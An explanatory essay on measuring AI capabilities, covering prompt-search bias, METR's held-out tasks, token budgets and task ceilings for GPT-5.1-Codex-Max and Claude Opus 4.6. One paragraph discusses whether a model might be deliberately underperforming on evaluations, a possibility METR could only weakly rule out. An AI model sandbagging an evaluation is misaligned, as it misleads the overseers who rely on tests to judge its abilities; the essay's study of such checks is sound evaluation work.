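A pass is weaker evidence of competence if the tester kept changing the prompt until the model passed. Suppose a model without the competence has a 10% chance of passing with each prompt, independently of the others. Its chance of passing at least once in 20 prompts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the probability of competence was 50% before the test, a pass would raise it only to about 53%, even if a competent model were certain to pass. The tester should set the number of prompts beforehand, or choose the best prompt on one set of questions and test it on another.

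METR first adjusts the software around a model on a small set of development tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. The adjustments can't be tailored to the final tasks, so a high score is less likely to result from a long search.

Testers also need a reason to stop when a model keeps failing. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget so far, and plotted the model's time horizon against tokens used. The time horizon rose little after the first 5 million. Anyone who still blamed the budget for the model's failures would have to explain why another 30 million tokens should help when the last 27 million hardly did.

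METR also checked for other possible obstacles. It tried two alternatives to its usual setup, including OpenAI's Codex software, and both seemed to do worse, although it couldn't run them on exactly the same tasks. It also reviewed failed runs and found seven tasks that were broken or unclear. Leaving those out raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, which was within the original margin of error.

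METR could not rule out some obstacles itself. OpenAI assured METR that it had not suppressed relevant abilities in the model and had shared any technique known to drastically improve the model's performance. METR listed these assurances in its report, stated that it had not verified them, and assumed they were true. It found no sign that the model was deliberately underperforming, but called its evidence on this weak. This kind of report is more useful than a bare statement that the model lacks an ability, because readers can see which assumptions the conclusion depends on.

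A test can show the upper limit of a model's ability only if it includes tasks that the model might fail. To check this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR calculated the time horizon of an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent on each task, and got about ten hours. That figure is inflated, because taking the best result on each task favors lucky runs, but it suggests that the tasks could have measured a much more capable model than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

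Newer models have since come much closer to the limit of what those tasks can measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks. METR later warned that those tasks could not reliably measure above 16 hours. In November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

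According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Tasks like this are again hard enough for current models to fail. But no program can score them, so a defender of hidden competence could now blame the judges for a failure. METR could check that excuse by adding test designs written by people and having its staff score all the designs without knowing which ones models wrote.
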